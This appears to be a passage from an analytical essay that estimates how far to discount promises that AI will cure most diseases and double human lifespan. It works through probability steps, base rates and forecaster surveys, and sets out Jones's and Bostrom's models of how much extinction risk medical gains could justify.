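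Cellular reprogramming, which tries to return adult cells to a younger state, is the most radical approach to have reached patients. It has extended the remaining lives of old mice. In January 2026 the FDA cleared the first human trial, by the Boston company Life Biosciences, for diseases of the optic nerve. The trial will mainly test safety in one eye, which is far from treating a whole body. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer cell biologist, expresses doubt that anyone can reprogramme cells throughout the body without serious side effects.

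Reprogramming matters to Amodei's case because a treatment that reversed ageing could achieve what the half-speed ageing in the table cannot. If doctors could make a 60-year-old's body 30 years younger, and repeat the treatment, the starting age would hardly matter. Amodei suggests that people might then reach "escape velocity", where medicine improves so fast that each passing year adds at least a year to the life a person has left. De Grey popularised the idea in *Escape Velocity* (2004). By Gompertz's law, reaching it would require death rates at every age to fall by about 8% a year, indefinitely. In rich countries, death rates among older people have lately fallen by 1% or 2% in a good year. Olshansky calls escape velocity "voodoo demography". He also reports that de Grey once gave 90% odds that the necessary treatments would arrive between 2015 and 2040, provided they received massive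 funding.

### Measuring ageing without waiting

Amodei thinks the most important missing piece may be a reliable biomarker, a measurement from blood or tissue that shows how fast someone is ageing. With one, researchers could test a drug in months. He adds that people must not be able to "Goodhart" it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people aim at it, as when a school raises its exam results by teaching only what is on the exam.

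Researchers already have candidate measures of ageing called epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical tags on DNA. Two good trials have used them. In the CALERIE trial of about 220 healthy American adults, those asked to eat 25% fewer calories for two years managed about 12%. One clock showed them ageing 2% to 3% more slowly than the comparison group, but two others showed no clear effect. In a Swiss analysis of 777 people aged 70 and over, published in 2025, those who took omega-3 supplements for three years aged about three to four months less on several clocks. If the favourable CALERIE clock is right, Gompertz's law implies that keeping to the diet from age 30 until death would add about one year of life.

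Researchers calibrated the clocks on people ageing normally. A drug could change the chemical tags and leave the rest of the body as it was, just as dyeing grey hair does not make anyone younger. The only sure way to rule this out is to check that drugs which slow the clocks also delay death. Regulators considering bone density as a stand-in for fractures can look back at many drugs that prevented fractures, but no drug is known to slow ageing in people.

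Death rates can also mislead. Zhang and Gems (2026), in *Slowed Gompertzian ageing in long-lived C. elegans results from expansion of decrepitude*, followed individual worms on life-extending treatments. When a treatment made the death rate rise more slowly with age, it did so because the longest-lived worms spent more time in decline. When a treatment lowered the death rate overall, worms were more likely to have stayed healthy for longer. People may differ from worms, but a slower rise in the death rate, the route to 150 in the table, might also mean more years of frailty.

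### How much to discount it, and when anyone would know

The promise that AI will double the human lifespan needs a much larger discount than the promise that it will cure most diseases. Researchers have cured hepatitis C and greatly improved survival for several cancers, so forecasters can count successes and ask how many more AI might add. They have no such successes to count for slowing human ageing. Curing diseases would do little to make up for a failure to slow ageing, since eliminating even the diseases that kill the most people would leave life expectancy at about 90.

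Promises of a smaller gain in lifespan deserve a much smaller discount. If a drug made people age 10% more slowly from the age of 30, they would live about four and a half years longer on average, slightly more than they would gain if heart disease disappeared. Most of the scientists who criticised Olshansky's paper would be delighted with that. Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, has publicly taken the most optimistic position. In 2000 he bet Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. The bet concerns one exceptional person, and the two agreed that the necessary breakthrough would probably have to come by the middle of the century.

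Suppose, though, that a drug that halves the speed of ageing already exists, and that researchers give it to half of a large group of 70-year-olds tomorrow. The treated and untreated groups would start with the same risk of death, and their risks would diverge only gradually. In the illustrative country above, 9.5% of the untreated group would die within five years, compared with 8.5% of the treated group. A trial would need about 27,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. After ten years the figures would be 22% and 18%, and about 2,700 people would be enough. The ten-year trial would end in late 2036, at the very end of Amodei's window, even with no time allowed for earlier safety trials or recruiting volunteers.

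A treatment that reversed ageing could be shown to work sooner. Making a 70-year-old's body 30 years younger would cut the risk of death about 13-fold, and a five-year trial of some 200 people would probably detect the effect. But either trial would show only that fewer people die in their seventies, not that the benefit lasts to 150. The oldest person ever recorded died at 122, so every estimate beyond that age is an extrapolation. A 30-year-old who began treatment today would not break Calment's record until 2119 or turn 150 until 2146. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that people might double the lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without knowing it yet.

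## Working out the discount

Human trials take years, AI is improving quickly, and nobody has yet slowed ageing in people. Forecasters can turn facts like these into a discount by breaking a promise into steps and multiplying the chances of each step. They can also start from how often similar promises have come true and adjust for what is new. Both methods rely on judgement, so most figures in the three worked examples are illustrative. Readers can replace any figure they disagree with and redo the calculation.

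### Multiplying the steps

Amodei's promise about disease needs four things to happen in order. Powerful AI has to arrive early enough, and it has to speed up research about as much as he expects. The treatments that researchers then find have to work in patients, and enough patients have to receive them. The chance of all four is

step 1 × step 2 given step 1 × step 3 given steps 1 and 2 × step 4 given steps 1 to 3.

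The "given" in step 3 means that someone judging it should imagine a world in which powerful AI exists and has already transformed research, and then ask how often its drugs would work. Success at one step can make the next more likely. If a traveller has to change trains and her first train runs on time, it is probably not snowing, so her second is more likely to run on time too.

The product is the probability that one version of the promise comes true by one date. Recalculating it with a later date shows how much of the discount is due to delay, and recalculating it with a smaller benefit shows how much is due to the size of the benefit promised.

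### FDA approval of an AI-designed drug by the end of 2027

Only zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, is likely to meet this deadline, since the FDA should decide on it by mid-March. The promise therefore depends on whether the FDA approves it and whether people accept that AI designed it.

Approval is likely. From 2011 to 2020 the FDA approved about 91% of the drugs that companies submitted, and zasocitinib's results look better than average. The medical news site AJMC (2025) reported that patients generally tolerated the drug well, with no new safety problems through week 24. AJMC (2026) reported that more than 90% of patients who responded to it were still benefiting at week 60. If the FDA asked for more information in March, Takeda would have about nine months to win a second decision. A reasonable estimate of the chance of approval is 93%, with a range of 85% to 97%.

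Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is much less certain. A prediction-market question, *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, excludes drugs from existing chemical libraries if AI "played no generative role". Nimbus found zasocitinib by screening compounds with machine learning and physics simulations, so it might be excluded, though most headline writers would probably call it an AI drug. The chance that it counts could be 15%, 50% or 90%, depending on who is judging.

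Multiplying the two gives 13% with the low inputs, 47% with the middle ones and 87% with the high ones. Moving only the chance of approval from low to high raises the middle result from 43% to 49%, while moving only the label raises it from 14% to 84%. Anyone deciding how far to discount this promise should therefore first ask what the person making it means by "AI-designed".

### Halving deaths from one major disease by 2036

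A far milder version of the promise in Amodei's investor video is that in 2036 the age-adjusted US death rate from at least one of cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's will be less than half its 2026 level.

For step 1, powerful AI would have to arrive by about the end of 2031. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of their field at nearly all the work of every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Amodei's powerful AI has to be better at science than this AGI but need not master every occupation.

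In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if that happened, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a 20% chance by 2039, so the chance by 2031 must be well below that, perhaps 7%.

That is probably too low, because the panel has underestimated progress on tests. In the same survey, the median expert forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also found that experts were underestimating progress on benchmarks. A middle figure of 20% allows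 for this. The high figure is 60%, though company leaders who expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029 would go higher (their forecasts are summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

Step 2 requires that powerful AI speed up research enough to put a treatment capable of halving deaths into trials within about a year. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects desk-based research, including early-stage molecular biology, to flourish by 2030. Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight senior researchers, who named running experiments, publishing and data analysis as the slowest parts of their projects. AI could plausibly shorten the last two. The inputs for this step are 20%, 50% and 80%.

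Step 3 is the chance that the treatment works and wins approval in time. OpenAI puts the median clinical development of an innovative drug at 8.3 years. Suppose AI speeds up the four years before trials and half of clinical development tenfold, while the other half takes as long as before. The total is then 4 ÷ 10 + 4.15 ÷ 10 + 4.15, or about five years. Powerful AI that arrived at the end of 2031 would deliver its first drugs at the end of 2036, too late to affect that year's deaths. To meet the deadline, AI would have to arrive earlier or trials would have to shorten much more than this. The inputs are therefore 3%, 15% and 50%.

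Step 4 can happen quickly. American deaths from AIDS fell by more than half between 1995 and 1998, after doctors began combining drugs that stop the virus from multiplying. But heart disease and Alzheimer's do more of their damage before anyone notices, and cancer is many diseases, each of which may need its own treatment. The inputs are 10%, 25% and 60%.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Answer when only this input moves from low to high |
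|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI by the end of 2031 | 5% | 20% | 60% | 0.09% to 1.1% |
| 2. A strong enough treatment enters trials | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.15% to 0.6% |
| 3. It works and wins approval in time | 3% | 15% | 50% | 0.08% to 1.3% |
| 4. Enough patients get it for deaths to halve | 10% | 25% | 60% | 0.15% to 0.9% |
| **All four** | **0.003%** | **0.4%** | **14%** | |

Step 3 affects the answer most, followed closely by the arrival of powerful AI. Even if powerful AI were certain to exist by the end of 2031, the middle column would give only 1.9%. For the promise to have a 50% chance of coming true, each of the four steps would need a probability of about 84%.

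Deaths could also fall by half without powerful AI, though that has never happened for these diseases in so short a time. The American death rate from heart disease fell by about 30% between 2000 and 2010, an unusually good decade. At its recent pace, the cancer death rate would fall by about 12% in ten years. A 0.5% chance that ordinary medicine halves deaths by 2036 seems fair, and it brings the middle total to 0.9%.

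A later deadline or a smaller benefit changes the result a great deal:

| Version of the promise | Through powerful AI | By other means, if that fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths halved by 2036 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Deaths cut by a quarter by 2036 | 1.5% | 15% | 16% |
| Deaths halved by 2056 | 20% | 40% | 52% |

The second row keeps the middle figures for steps 1 and 2 but raises steps 3 and 4 to 30% and 50%, because a smaller effect requires a less remarkable drug and fewer patients. For 2056 the four inputs are 50%, 80%, 70% and 70%. The 40% in that row is based on the heart disease death rate, which more than halved between 1980 and 2010 without AI. On these figures, the main discount on a halving is for delay, and AI accounts for less than half of the total even after thirty years.

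### Lives of 150 years

The lifespan promise could come true by 2036 if it means that a treatment will exist by then that gives people who start it at 30 an average lifespan of 150. Nobody could confirm this for more than a century, so the steps concern whether the treatment exists, even if nobody knows yet that it works.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI by the end of 2031 | 5% | 20% | 60% |
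| 2. By 2036 researchers find a treatment that clearly slows or reverses human ageing | 0.5% | 5% | 40% |
| 3. It is strong enough for an average of 150 | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| 4. People can take it safely for decades | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| **All four** | **1 in 2 million** | **1 in 4,000** | **6%** |

Step 2 changes the middle answer most, from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 500. Step 3 has the next largest effect, because the drug would have to slow ageing to about a third of its current speed. Even a drug that slowed it by a tenth would be the field's greatest success so far.

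The smallest numbers here deserve little trust, because there is surely more than a 1 in 2 million chance that the calculation rests on a mistake about biology. If the chance of such a mistake is 1%, and 150-year lives would then have a 5% chance, this adds 0.05 percentage points, which is twice the middle answer. It is reasonable to put the chance of 150-year lives well under 1% without being more precise.

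### Starting from a base rate

The other method needs a record of past promises. The best one comes from *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, in which 5 of 101 promising findings had led to licensed treatments after about twenty years. That gives starting odds of 5 to 96, or about 0.05. New evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds to 0.26, a chance of about 21%, and a ratio of 20 raises them to 1.04, a chance of about 51%.

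The study shows how strong such evidence would have to be. All 5 licensed findings had a favourable randomised trial, and so did 14 of the 96 that were never licensed. Findings that succeeded were about 7 times as likely to have a favourable trial (100% against 15%) and about 4 times as likely to have reached a randomised trial at all. A ratio of 5 is therefore roughly as strong as learning that a finding had reached a randomised trial, and a ratio of 20 is nearly three times as strong as learning that the trial was favourable. AlphaFold, with a ratio of perhaps 1.5, would raise the 5% only to about 7%.

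The definition of success matters as much as the evidence:

| What counts as success | Share of the 101 | With a ratio of 5 | With a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one favourable randomised trial | 19% | 54% | 82% |
| A licence | 5% | 21% | 51% |
| Wide use | 1% | 5% | 17% |

This base rate concerns single findings, each of which promised one treatment, so the 51% is not the chance that AI will cure most diseases. Curing most diseases would take hundreds of successes, many against diseases for which researchers do not yet have a promising finding. The findings in the study also had two decades to succeed, twice as long as Amodei allows.

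The base rate is more useful for judging how many findings AI would have to produce. If powerful AI generated 1,000 findings as good as those 101, about 50 would lead to a licensed medicine and 10 to one in wide use. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year, so a tenfold rise in new medicines would require about 10,000 such findings a year, or much better ones. If the old pattern held, about a quarter of those findings would go into randomised trials.

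### What outside forecasters expect

None of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions matches the three promises exactly, but several come close. In August and September 2025 it asked its LEAP panel what share of sales of recently approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. The 2027 forecast implies that the median expert thought it at least as likely as not that such a drug would be on sale by then. That fits the middle estimate of 47% for an approval, especially as many of the more optimistic panelists defined "AI-discovered" broadly. Some of the doubters asked whether older statistical methods count as AI.

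Panelists disagreed much more about 2040. The top quarter of experts expected at least 50% of those sales to come from AI-discovered drugs, and the bottom quarter expected 10% or less. Superforecasters, who are often more cautious than the experts, were more optimistic, with a median of 45%. Several panelists pointed out that one very successful drug could decide the outcome. Zasocitinib might be that drug, as Takeda has estimated its peak sales at up to $6 billion, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*. But AI's share of sales doesn't measure how many people it cures. By 2040 AI may have contributed to most new drugs, and those drugs may be only slightly better than earlier ones.

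In June and July 2026 the institute asked panelists to forecast health outcomes under two scenarios, one in which AI progress by 2030 is slow and one in which it is rapid. The institute had described the rapid scenario in an earlier wave as one in which AI shortens years of research to days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The forecasts for that scenario therefore show what experts expect for health if much of Amodei's premise holds.

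| Outcome | Latest figure | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | About 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy, 2100 | 79 | 85 | 95 |

These are the median expert's answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The 80% fall in deaths from the three infections is a very large benefit, but it comes in 2050, about twenty years after AI would have learned to develop cures. Many forecasters doubted step 4, that new treatments would matter much in the near term, because they blamed the deaths on poverty and weak health systems. Others thought AI might reduce the deaths by making poor countries richer, a route the four steps leave out.

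The forecast for life expectancy implies an even larger discount on Amodei's promise. He expects life expectancy to reach about 150 years, a gain of 71 for Americans. The median expert expects Americans to gain 16 years by 2100 even with rapid progress, which is less than a quarter as much over a far longer period. Some of that gain would only bring Americans level with people in Monaco and San Marino, whose longer lives forecasters cited as evidence that the US could catch up. *Health forecasting*, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, projects that global life expectancy will rise by 8.6 years for men and 7.4 for women by 2100. The median doesn't show how likely experts think extreme outcomes are, and a few may think 150 is possible.

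Another of the panel's figures, 23% for rapid progress by 2030, can't be used as the chance for step 1. It is the average expert's forecast of the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who was sure that a quarter of them would choose it would answer 25%, even if she saw almost no chance of a majority choosing it. In 2025 the institute reported the figure as the chance of rapid progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

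People closer to the industry expect smaller changes. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) cites survey data suggesting that the number of new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% over three to five years. That is far less than a tenfold increase, although the respondents were presumably thinking of today's tools. Hebenstreit's survey of senior researchers was about the speed of research, so it bears on step 2 but doesn't estimate the probability of a cure by any date.

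### Which past cases to count

The choice of reference class can decide the answer before any evidence comes in. Four sets of past cases, all of which seem relevant to a promise about curing cancer, give very different starting points:

| Past cases | Share that succeeded | After evidence with a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Promising laboratory findings, licensed within about 20 years | 5% | 21% |
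| Drugs that entered human trials, approved | 8% | 30% |
| Drugs that entered Phase 3, passed it | 58% | 87% |
| American deadlines for curing cancer, ending cancer deaths or halving them | 0 of 4 | 0% |

The chance of zero in the last row cannot be right, because four failures do not prove that success is impossible, and no amount of evidence could raise a chance of zero. A traditional remedy, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes the chance 1 in 6. Evidence with a ratio of 5 would then raise the chance of meeting the next cancer deadline to 50%, which is far too generous. The rule assumes that the forecaster started out knowing nothing, but this forecaster also knows how slowly cancer deaths have fallen. The four cases also concern one disease in one country, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated cases would be.

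A sceptic can pick the first row and an optimist the third, and both can defend the choice. Agreeing on a reference class before working out the answer would at least stop them from choosing one for the result it gives. It is better to give each step its own reference class. Past drugs are a good guide to whether a treatment will pass Phase 3, because powerful AI will have to test its drugs on the same kind of patients. Past launches, such as those of the hepatitis C and AIDS drugs, are a good guide to how fast a treatment reaches people. That leaves people to argue about precedent mainly in steps 1 and 2, where past cases are least useful.

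### A technology without a precedent

Many optimists would reject reference classes altogether, arguing that no past case involved anything like powerful AI. In LEAP's 2025 survey, panelists who expected AI to help solve a Millennium Prize Problem mostly ignored base rates or argued that AI had fundamentally changed the situation. The doubters replied that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Several also noted that AI could solve fewer than 10% of FrontierMath's hardest problems, but that argument was out of date a year later, when a model solved nearly all of a corrected set.

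This should make anyone hesitate before treating today's failure rates as a permanent limit on AI. It applies less to medicine, because mathematicians can check an answer without enrolling patients. Drug research has also had unprecedented technologies before. According to OpenAI, chemists' ability to make large sets of compounds has improved 800-fold and DNA sequencing a billion-fold, yet a new drug now costs about $2.6 billion to develop, compared with about $5 million in the 1960s. Optimists can fairly reply that neither technology could think for itself. But a researcher in 1990 who heard that sequencing would become a billion times better could also have argued that the past was no longer a guide.

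Someone who cannot decide between the two views can give weight to both. If the high column for halving deaths by 2036 has a 30% chance of being right and the middle column has a 70% chance, the combined answer is 0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 0.4%, or about 4.5%. That is about eleven times the middle answer, and nearly all of it comes from the optimistic view, so the weight given to that view matters more than any single input in the table. Even a reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will break with past experience should expect the promise to fail about 19 times in 20.

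### Whether multiplying steps makes everything look impossible

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls a common misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". A well-known example is the journalist Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump, the eventual nominee, had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each.

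jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's three complaints. Forecasters fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the early steps had succeeded, so their later probabilities are too low. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the same end. And because people like to give middling probabilities, adding more steps can drive the chance of anything towards zero, which tempts a motivated sceptic to add more.

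The first complaint can make a large difference to the estimate for 2036. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that disease is fairly easy for a very intelligent system to treat, in which case steps 2, 3 and 4 have chances of 90%, 55% and 65%. If disease is hard, they have chances of 40%, 5% and 15%. The averages are 50%, 15% and 25%, the same as in the middle column, and multiplying them gives 1.9%. The correct method is to multiply within each case first, which gives 32% for the easy case and 0.3% for the hard one. Weighting these by 1 in 5 and 4 in 5 gives 6.7%.

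The correct answer is three and a half times as high, because success at one step is evidence that diseases are easy to cure, which raises the odds at the next. If steps 2 and 3 both succeed, the chance that step 4 does too is 58%, not 25%. With a 20% chance that powerful AI arrives, the chance of success through AI rises from 0.4% to 1.3%. The higher figure suits anyone who believes that diseases are either all easy or all hard to cure.

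The other two complaints weaken the estimate less. It already includes a route that does not need powerful AI, and it has only four steps, each of which has to happen for AI to deliver the cures in time. Splitting the trials into Phases 1, 2 and 3 with a 50% chance at each would have made the answer smaller without adding information.

jefftk had a personal reason to answer Yudkowsky, who had called his estimate of the chance of reviving people from frozen bodies an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. He replied that he had made each probability depend on the earlier steps having succeeded, and that he had wanted the answer to come out high. He agreed that it is hard to update far enough on events that one has only imagined. But he argued that guessing the whole chance at once is usually worse, and pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many people will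 end up buying something by estimating how many will get through each stage. Those businesses can check each stage against real customers, which nobody can do for diseases that AI has not yet cured, so his comparison supports the method more than it supports any particular numbers.

An optimist can just as easily make the opposite mistake by listing ten routes to a cancer cure, giving each a 10% chance of success by 2036, and announcing a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. The 65% figure is correct only if the routes fail independently. If most of them would fail for the same reason, such as trials that take eight years, the chance is much closer to 10%.

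## How much risk the promised cures could justify

Someone who puts a 1% chance on the promised cures may still think AI companies should hurry, because a small chance of saving millions of people is worth a lot. People who want speed say that every year of delay leaves patients to die of diseases AI could have cured. People who want caution answer that powerful AI might kill everyone, and that safety researchers could use the extra time to reduce that risk. Discounting the promised cures weakens the case for speed by an amount we can calculate with simple arithmetic.

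### A count of lives

About 60 million people die each year. Let *s* be the share of those deaths that the promised cures would prevent, and *p* the probability that the promise holds. On average, a year's delay then costs 60 million × *s* × *p* lives. Human extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, so the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by

60 million × *s* × *p* ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.73% × *s* × *p*.

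If the cures would prevent 80% of deaths, the results are:

| Probability that the promise holds | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48 million | 0.6 percentage points |
| 50% | 24 million | 0.3 points |
| 10% | 4.8 million | 0.06 points |
| 1% | 480,000 | 0.006 points |

Whether a year's delay would cut the risk that much depends on how high the risk is and how fast safety research reduces it. If researchers can remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a year's delay cuts a 10% risk by one percentage point, which justifies the delay even if the cures are certain. At the same rate, it cuts a 1% risk by 0.1 points, which justifies the delay only if the promise has less than about a 17% chance of coming true.

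Discounting for slower cures affects this count less than one might expect, because holding AI back by a year holds the cures back by a year whether they come five or twenty years after powerful AI. But the later they come, the more time ordinary medicine has to find its own cures, and deaths that it would prevent anyway are no reason to hurry. The middle estimates for 2056 were a 20% chance that powerful AI halves deaths from a major disease, and a 40% chance that other medicine does so if AI does not. If the two are independent, there is only a 12% chance (20% × 60%) that AI halves those deaths when other medicine would not have. Halving deaths from heart disease would prevent about 15% of all deaths at American rates. A year's delay would then mean about a million more expected deaths, which a cut in extinction risk of 0.013 percentage points would offset.

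The count leaves out three important things:

- **Years of life.** Eliminating heart disease would add a little over four years to the average American life. Since 31% of Americans die of it, each person spared would gain about 14 years. Extinction would cost the average person about 40. Counting years instead of lives therefore cuts the break-even figure of 0.6 points to about 0.2. If the cures also stopped ageing, each survivor could gain centuries, and the count of lives would greatly understate the cost of waiting.
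- **Future generations.** If 100 million people a year would otherwise be born for the next thousand years, extinction would prevent 100 billion lives, twelve times as many as exist now. Counting them equally lowers the break-even figure to about 0.04 points.
- **Harms short of extinction.** AI might help someone start an epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity, or help a government hold power for ever. If a delay also made these less likely, the count understates its value. It also ignores what people would lose by waiting for AI's other benefits, such as higher incomes.

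### Jones's choice between growth and survival

*The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, compares the benefits of AI with the risk of extinction and asks how much risk a society should accept for faster economic growth. A leading economics journal published a version in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. Jones told SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, that AI could matter more than electricity or the internet but might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

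Jones's answer depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called *γ* (gamma). When *γ* is 1, every doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount to their well-being, without limit. When *γ* is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person spends in a year. If an average American's well-being is set at 6 a year to match that ratio, the ceiling is 7 when *γ* is 2. Unlimited wealth would then make life only one-sixth better, while extinction would take away all of it.

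In Jones's simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. As people grow richer, they value a year of life more relative to extra spending. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly spending, because 10% growth is ten times the 1% risk. If *γ* is 1, they should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, they should never start. Jones calls the 1% and 2% "completely made up", so the results are useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on *γ*.

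His second model doesn't need a figure for the danger. People decide once whether to adopt AI, and if it goes wrong everyone dies immediately. Adoption is worthwhile if

(1 − risk of extinction) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI,

so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI). Welfare here is the well-being of everyone alive at each date, added up over the future, with later years counting slightly less. Without AI, spending grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. With AI, spending grows by 10% a year. Jones calculated the acceptable risk if AI leaves the death rate alone, and again if it halves the rate and so doubles life expectancy to 200. The two middle rows apply his formula to smaller medical gains.

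| Share of the promised cut in deaths that arrives | Life expectancy | Acceptable risk, *γ* close to 1 | Acceptable risk, *γ* = 2 | Acceptable risk, *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| A tenth | 105 | 37% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Half | 133 | 46% | 17% | 14% |
| All | 200 | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Longer life raises the acceptable risk so much because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and the risk of extinction are "in the same units". Both concern the chance of being alive, and a person who already has plenty of money still wants to improve that chance. With *γ* at 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Ordinary fast growth plus a tenth of the promised medical gain would justify a slightly higher risk.

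In this model, the extra risk that medical gains justify shrinks almost in proportion to the gains. With *γ* at 2, the full medical gain adds 24 percentage points to the acceptable risk, half of it adds 12 and a tenth adds 2.4. Lowering the probability of the gain has nearly the same effect as lowering its size. If there is only a 10% chance that AI halves the death rate, and otherwise it brings growth alone, the acceptable risk is 8%. Delay matters much less. If the death rate halves twenty years after people adopt AI, the acceptable risk is still about 23%, because most of the people who would benefit have not yet been born.

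The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected Americans in 2100 to live ten years longer if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. In Jones's model, raising life expectancy by ten years, from 100 to 110, would justify a risk of about 9%. Roughly half of that comes from assuming growth of 10% a year, another promise that probably needs its own discount. If growth rises only from 2% to 3% and people get a tenth of the medical gain, the acceptable risk is about 4%.

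Counting future people more heavily calls for more caution if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, Jones found that counting later years almost equally raises the acceptable risk to more than 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. The figure is this high partly because he assumes that birth rates stay the same, so the population grows faster when fewer people die. So he also checked a simpler case in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans then justifies a 50% risk. By the same reasoning, a gain of 50 years would justify a 33% risk, and a gain of ten years 9%.

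These high figures depend on AI being the only way to get the cures. Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, and assumes that death rates without AI stay the same for ever. If people could reach the same medicine a century later by safer means, future generations would lose a century of better health, which is very little compared with their whole future. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends the model to allow for such a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code that calculated the best pause, and found that after the correction, pausing is the better choice with some inputs.

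### Bostrom's case for surgery

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has warned about the dangers of very capable AI for more than two decades, considered only people now alive in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), leaving out future generations. He asked when launching AI far more capable than any human would be best for them. Other writers had compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day.

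He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for as long as they live. At about 0.07% a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies. Launching therefore adds to people's expected years of life if

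(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. Bostrom also gives the result if success means 60 more years instead of 1,400, and the acceptable risk falls to 33%. A gain of four years, about what eliminating heart disease would bring, would justify a risk of 9%.

Bostrom's 1,400 years is far beyond the 150 that Amodei promises, and there is little reason to expect even 150. Yet the argument weakens very little if 1,400-year lives are treated as unlikely. Someone who gives them only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects no gain, should by this formula accept a 25% risk of extinction. This result is a reason to distrust the formula, which values the thousandth extra year as highly as the first. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and in some versions of his model an extra year is worth less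 to someone who already has many. He also tries counting each later year for 3% less than the one before, because people may care less about the distant future. With the 3% reduction alone, a certain 1,400 years justifies a 44% risk, and a 1% chance of it justifies only 0.8%.

In practice people can also wait, and the 97% figure applies only if they cannot. Bostrom next assumes that safety work lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths. In his equations, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

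(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, *m*₁ is the chance after a success, and *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. With his figures for lifespan, and safety work that removes 10% of the risk each year, this comes to about 19%. People facing a lower risk should launch at once, and people facing a higher one should wait. The formula also shows what happens if success adds fewer years:

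| Years left to live if the launch succeeds | Acceptable risk, now or never | Risk below which to launch at once | Best wait if the risk is 20% | Best wait if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (Bostrom's assumption) | 97% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 200 | 80% | 15% | 2.5 years | 11 years |
| 100 | 60% | 12% | 5 years | 14 years |
| 60 | 33% | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 50 | 20% | 4% | 16 years | 24 years |

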